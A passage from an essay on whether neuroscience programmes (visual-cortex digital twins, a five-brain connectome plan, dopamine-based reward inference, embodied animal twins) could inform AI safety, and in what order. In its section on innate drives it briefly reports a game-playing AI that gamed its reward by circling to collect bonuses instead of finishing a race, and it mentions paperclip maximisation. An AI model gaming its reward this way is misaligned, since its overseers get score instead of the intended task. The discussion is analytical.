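Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies of visual areas and found that accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of recording time. By extending the curves, they estimated that capturing 80% of the explainable variation would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A single session with Neuropixels, a widely used electrode probe, lasts at most three to four hours. The macaque V1 recording would fit into one session, but V4 would take several days of recording from the same neurons.

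These figures are optimistic because most of the studies used still photographs and tested each twin on pictures similar to its training data. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) gives about 70% as the ceiling for the mouse twin that Wang and colleagues built. That figure is a correlation, which Mineault and colleagues would square to compare it with their 80% target. The result is only about half of the explainable variation, and a twin would need a correlation of about 0.9 to reach the target. Part of the gap may arise because Wang and colleagues' twin predicts responses to films, which are harder to model than photographs.

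Areas further from the eye are harder to model because they probably need a more complex core, the part of a twin that needs the most data. In the roadmap's fit to one study of mouse V1, the core needs about 185 times as much data to move as far along its curve as the readout moves along its own when recording time doubles. Researchers can ease the problem by pooling recordings from many animals, and perhaps by starting with a core from a lower area.

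If that works, twins of V1 will be a real help in modeling later visual areas, perhaps including the postrhinal cortex, where hunger strengthens the response to food cues. But suppose a twin of the postrhinal cortex needed 60 hours of recording from scratch and 20 hours with a borrowed core. A laboratory that could record for 60 hours would not need the V1 twin. V1 would have to come first only if the longer recording were impossible and no other core, such as one from an image-recognition network, would work in its place.

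A visual core is likely to help much less in the hypothalamus, because it turns pictures into features, which are of little use for predicting neurons that respond to a companion's touch or to the hormones that signal a lack of salt. Mineault and colleagues suggest that different parts of the brain may need different kinds of model. Digital twins may suit the sensory cortex, while models that predict neural activity from earlier activity may be better elsewhere.

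*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the activity of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. The model can predict a neuron's activity from what the mouse sees, what other neurons are doing, what happened a moment ago, or any mixture of these. A model of the hypothalamus could use the same design, so work on visual cortex can supply useful methods even where its findings don't apply.

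The same study also shows the limits of using data from one brain area to model another. Willeke and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving with more data, but that making the model larger stopped helping beyond a moderate size. They were short of recordings even for V1, which neuroscientists have recorded from on an enormous scale. More V1 recordings can make up for a shortage of recordings from the hypothalamus only to the extent that the two areas have something in common. Willeke and colleagues also review earlier work on the motor cortex of monkeys and humans, in which pretraining on other data only partly overcame the differences between recordings.

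### Starting where it is easiest

Visual cortex is probably the easiest place to start. Experimenters can control what the animal sees, check a model against seventy years of research on V1, and practise on large existing datasets. The MICrONS project worked out its methods there, and that experience will help anyone who tries the same thing in a deeper structure.

However, this partly describes steps that researchers have already taken. Liu and colleagues could already record from the hypothalamus and control its cells. A funder who accepts that vision was a good training ground can reasonably conclude that the next grant should go to someone who will apply what was learned there.

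It is also hard to say when the sensory work would be finished, and if the study of motivation had to wait for a complete model of primary visual cortex (V1), it might never begin. Mineault and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's estimate that neuroscientists did not know what 85% of V1 was doing, although V1 is one of the best-understood areas in the brain. The estimate predates today's large recordings, but the newest models still become more accurate with more data.

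Understanding the sensory cortex would not necessarily make the hypothalamus and brainstem much easier to understand. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko argue that researchers who study the cortex can rely on shared circuit principles, but those who study the hypothalamus and brainstem may have to work out what thousands of cell types do, one by one. On this view, knowledge of the cortex may help little with the hypothalamus, much as knowing one city's street plan doesn't help someone learn another's.

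Extending the perceptual approach to more of the brain doesn't by itself reveal much about motivation or values. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model of activity across the whole human brain, including regions involved in reward and choice. Yet the model's developers say a fundamental limitation is that it treats the brain as "a passive observer of naturalistic stimuli" and doesn't model an agent that produces behaviour. Researchers could therefore improve such a model for years without studying what the person in the scanner wanted.

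### Byrnes's case for the opposite order

Byrnes thinks that starting with the cortex could do harm, because people could learn to build very capable AI before anyone knew how to give it compassion. So he would like neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, ideally a very long time before anyone understands the cortex.

In his view, the field is doing the opposite. He says almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms concentrate on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. When they study reward, they mostly ask how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates that signal. He also expects the cortex to be easier to understand because its circuits are fairly uniform. If he is right, the work will happen in the order he fears unless people make an effort to change it.

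This is awkward for defenders of twins. A twin describes what an adult cortex has learned and reveals little about the learning rule, so building one probably doesn't bring the danger much closer. But the more we learned from a twin about how the whole cortex learns and plans, the more Byrnes would have to worry about it. Someone who promotes V1 as the route to understanding human intelligence is promising knowledge that Byrnes hopes will come late.

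His argument also has a weakness, because AI developers may not need to know how the cortex works. Asterisk recounts how, by around 2020, many of them had accepted that simple, general methods with huge amounts of data and computing power did better than designs borrowed from the brain. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, draws little on neuroscience. Marblestone thinks that modern AI has largely mastered network designs and learning rules, and that training signals are the part still to be explored. If so, holding back research on the cortex won't delay powerful AI by much, because people can build powerful learners without that research.

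That objection does not refute the other half of Byrnes's argument. If powerful learners are coming anyway, research into what makes people care about one another becomes more urgent, provided the results would be useful in machines built very differently from brains. Every programme that tries to study motivation directly raises the question of whether its results would be useful in such machines.

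### Mapping the wiring of five brains

In their IFP essay, Marblestone and Payne propose a $150 million plan to map five mammals' brains. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest would cover five years of running costs.

The schedule is ambitious. In the first year, the team would install the equipment and release images of a pilot block of ten cubic millimetres. By the end of the second year, it would have mapped a whole male mouse brain, which is about fifty times as large. In the third year, it would concentrate on labelling reward circuits. In the fourth, it would add three more species and hold a public event where alignment researchers could search the maps for circuits that steer behaviour.

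This plan doesn't depend on a model of visual cortex, so it is a counterexample to the technical claim, at least as a plan. It is uncertain whether the team could keep to the budget. Marblestone and Payne forecast that a mouse connectome could cost about $30 million in the near future. The biggest expense has been paying people to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron. Mineault and colleagues, who include both men, cite an estimate that this would take between 300,000 and a million person-years for a mouse brain with existing methods. Marblestone and Payne hope to avoid most of this work by giving neurons molecular "barcodes" that a microscope can read, so that software can recognise the same cell from one slice to the next. According to the roadmap, it remains to be seen whether barcodes can remove the bottleneck.

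A complete wiring map of a brain would show which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly, and it would leave out many of the chemical signals that travel outside those connections. Robinson and Berridge's rats came to want salt because of signals from their bodies, and their wiring was presumably much the same as it had been the day before. A map could show researchers which circuits might be responsible, but they would still need to record from the living animal and manipulate its cells to find out what those circuits do.

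Five brains is also a small comparison. The prairie vole is monogamous and the laboratory mouse is not, but they also differ in diet, habitat and many other respects, any of which might explain a difference in their wiring. With one brain of each kind, some differences could be peculiar to the individual. Anyone who dismisses twins because they reveal no goals should admit that a wiring diagram doesn't reveal any directly either, though it does include the circuits where the answer is likely to be.

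### Inferring what the brain rewards

In the roadmap, Mineault and colleagues propose studying goals by inferring the brain's loss functions, including its rewards. One of several methods they consider is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network's internal activity looks most like a brain's. If a network trained to recognise objects matched a brain area best, that would be some evidence that the area had learned from a similar objective.

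So far this method has trouble telling objectives apart. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to English podcasts equally well, although the listeners spoke only English. On nine sets of recordings from visual areas, ranging from V1 to the last stage of the object-recognition system, the scores of new networks had hardly improved in six years. This version of the alternative is therefore itself sensory work, and its lack of progress counts against both sides.

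Another method is to work backwards from dopamine. In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the dopamine signal, $r_t$ is the reward, $V(s_t)$ is how much reward the animal expected a moment ago, $V(s_{t+1})$ is how much more it expects now, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Researchers who know the other terms can solve for the reward:

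$$r_t = \delta_t + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a mouse takes a drink and its dopamine signal is 2. Before the drink, it expected a total of 5 units of reward, and now it expects 4 more. With no discounting, the drink was worth 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. But if researchers wrongly believed that the mouse had expected a total of only 3, they would conclude that the drink was worth 1. They can calculate the reward only if they know roughly what the animal expects, which they can't observe directly. Dopamine neurons also differ from one another, and their signals depend on the state of the body.

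This is still a more direct approach than modelling V1, because the dopamine signal depends on reward by definition. But the brain's reward function is hard to measure. Mineault and colleagues point out that it combines many drives, that most of these weaken as the animal satisfies them, and that they change over a lifetime. They also say that there is surprisingly little research on how brains represent internally generated rewards, with songbirds a notable exception.

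Methods that infer rewards from behaviour are so far practical only in small, simplified settings. They also rely on assumptions about how rational the animal is, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that more behavioural data cannot solve this problem. Mineault and colleagues hope that combining behaviour with brain recordings will help. It may, because a dopamine signal could rule out some explanations that fit the animal's choices equally well.

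### Twins with bodies

An embodied twin models a whole animal, including its brain, body and behaviour, in simulated surroundings. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews models that join a simulated nervous system to a simulated body, for species including worms, flies, zebrafish, rodents and humans. Researchers can intervene freely in such a model and read off quantities they can't measure in the animal. In one project described in the roadmap, a team trained a network to move a virtual rat the way real rats moved, and the network's activity came to resemble activity in the parts of the rats' brains that control movement.

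Mineault and colleagues say that an embodied twin could contain a sensory twin, so today's sensory twins have a stronger claim to be a first step towards this programme than towards the others. But an embodied twin could also work without one. Researchers can give a virtual fly sight by placing a virtual camera where its eyes would be. *Mus siliconus* (2026) proposes a mouse twin that combines anatomy, muscles, simulated neural activity and a sense of touch, and none of its four main components is a model of vision. Touch may be the better choice for a mouse, since rodents rely heavily on their whiskers, but it is harder to simulate because researchers need very fast cameras or sensors to track the whiskers.

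Adding behaviour to a model of sensory cortex doesn't necessarily add motivation. The *OmniMouse* model predicts behaviour, but only running speed and four measurements of the pupil. Stanford's Enigma Project also aims to learn how sight, neural activity and behaviour are related. A model like this might not represent what a mouse is running towards, even if it can predict that the mouse will run.

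Training the virtual animal can make the problem worse. Researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the animal for doing well at a task. If the programmers choose the reward, the animal's goal comes from them, even if its movements are lifelike.

One proposed standard of success is the embodied Turing test, in which an observer tries to tell a virtual animal from a real one. Suppose two virtual beavers both build convincing dams, one because it is copying recorded movements and the other because the sound of running water bothers it. Only the second would start building beside a loudspeaker playing the sound of a stream. Mineault and colleagues recommend testing virtual animals in unfamiliar environments, which might reveal this difference.

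They also acknowledge that the safety benefits of embodied twins rest on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. They hope that matching a brain and body as well as behaviour would rule out many dangerous forms of intelligence. But brains and bodies are not inherently safe, and an accurate twin of a person could inherit aggression and a desire for power along with the ability to cooperate.

### Whether innate drives would make AI safe

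All these programmes assume that knowing more about natural drives would help people build safer machines. Yet drives go wrong even in the animals that evolved them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* gives the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the timing of plant growth shifts, but the caribou keep to the old schedule. People have a similar problem with sugar, which was a good sign of nutritious food until factories began refining it.

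Chen and Macosko compare this with an AI playing a boat-racing game, which learned to score more by going round in circles and collecting bonuses than by finishing the race. An AI with copied human drives would live in conditions far stranger than a supermarket, so we should expect some of the drives to misfire there too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he finds hope in the maternal instinct, which lets a helpless baby control a much more intelligent mother. But parental instincts can also misfire, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick.

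Innate drives might still be a useful source of ideas. Many of them weaken as the animal satisfies them, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that an AI with such drives would be less likely to turn the whole world into paper clips, because each additional paper clip would be worth less to it. Much would depend on which drive the AI was modelled on. Thirst disappears after enough water, but the desire for food never fades completely, perhaps because the body can store fat, so an AI modelled on hunger might keep accumulating.

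Byrnes thinks that language models won't scale to true general intelligence and that developers will end up with something more like a brain. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if large enough language models turn out to suffice, Byrnes's account of the brain has little to contribute to AI safety. He also warns that methods that steer a human brain might not work on a superintelligence. These doubts apply less to twins, because if twins ever help make a vision system harder to fool, the benefit won't depend on whether the system has anything like a hypothalamus.

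### How much time there is

The five-brain project would take five years once funded, and Marblestone expects research on how the brain steers itself to need more than a few years to produce results. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues identified large recording projects, virtual animals and brain models as suitable for a coordinated effort over the following seven years. At the growth rates they give, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once would grow in that time by a factor of about 2.5 with electrodes and about 20 with microscopes, while the computing power behind AI would grow by a factor of between 300 and 16,000.

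Forecasts of general AI vary so widely that any of these programmes could look either hopelessly late or comfortably early. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050, using a more demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. The maps of five brains might be finished too close to the first date for anyone to use them, while the second would leave almost two decades to work out what they mean.

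The uncertainty is a reason to run the programmes in parallel. If a good model of visual cortex and a useful account of the hypothalamus each took five years, doing one after the other would take ten, which is too long on the earlier forecast. Two teams working at the same time could finish in five and share any methods that proved useful to both.
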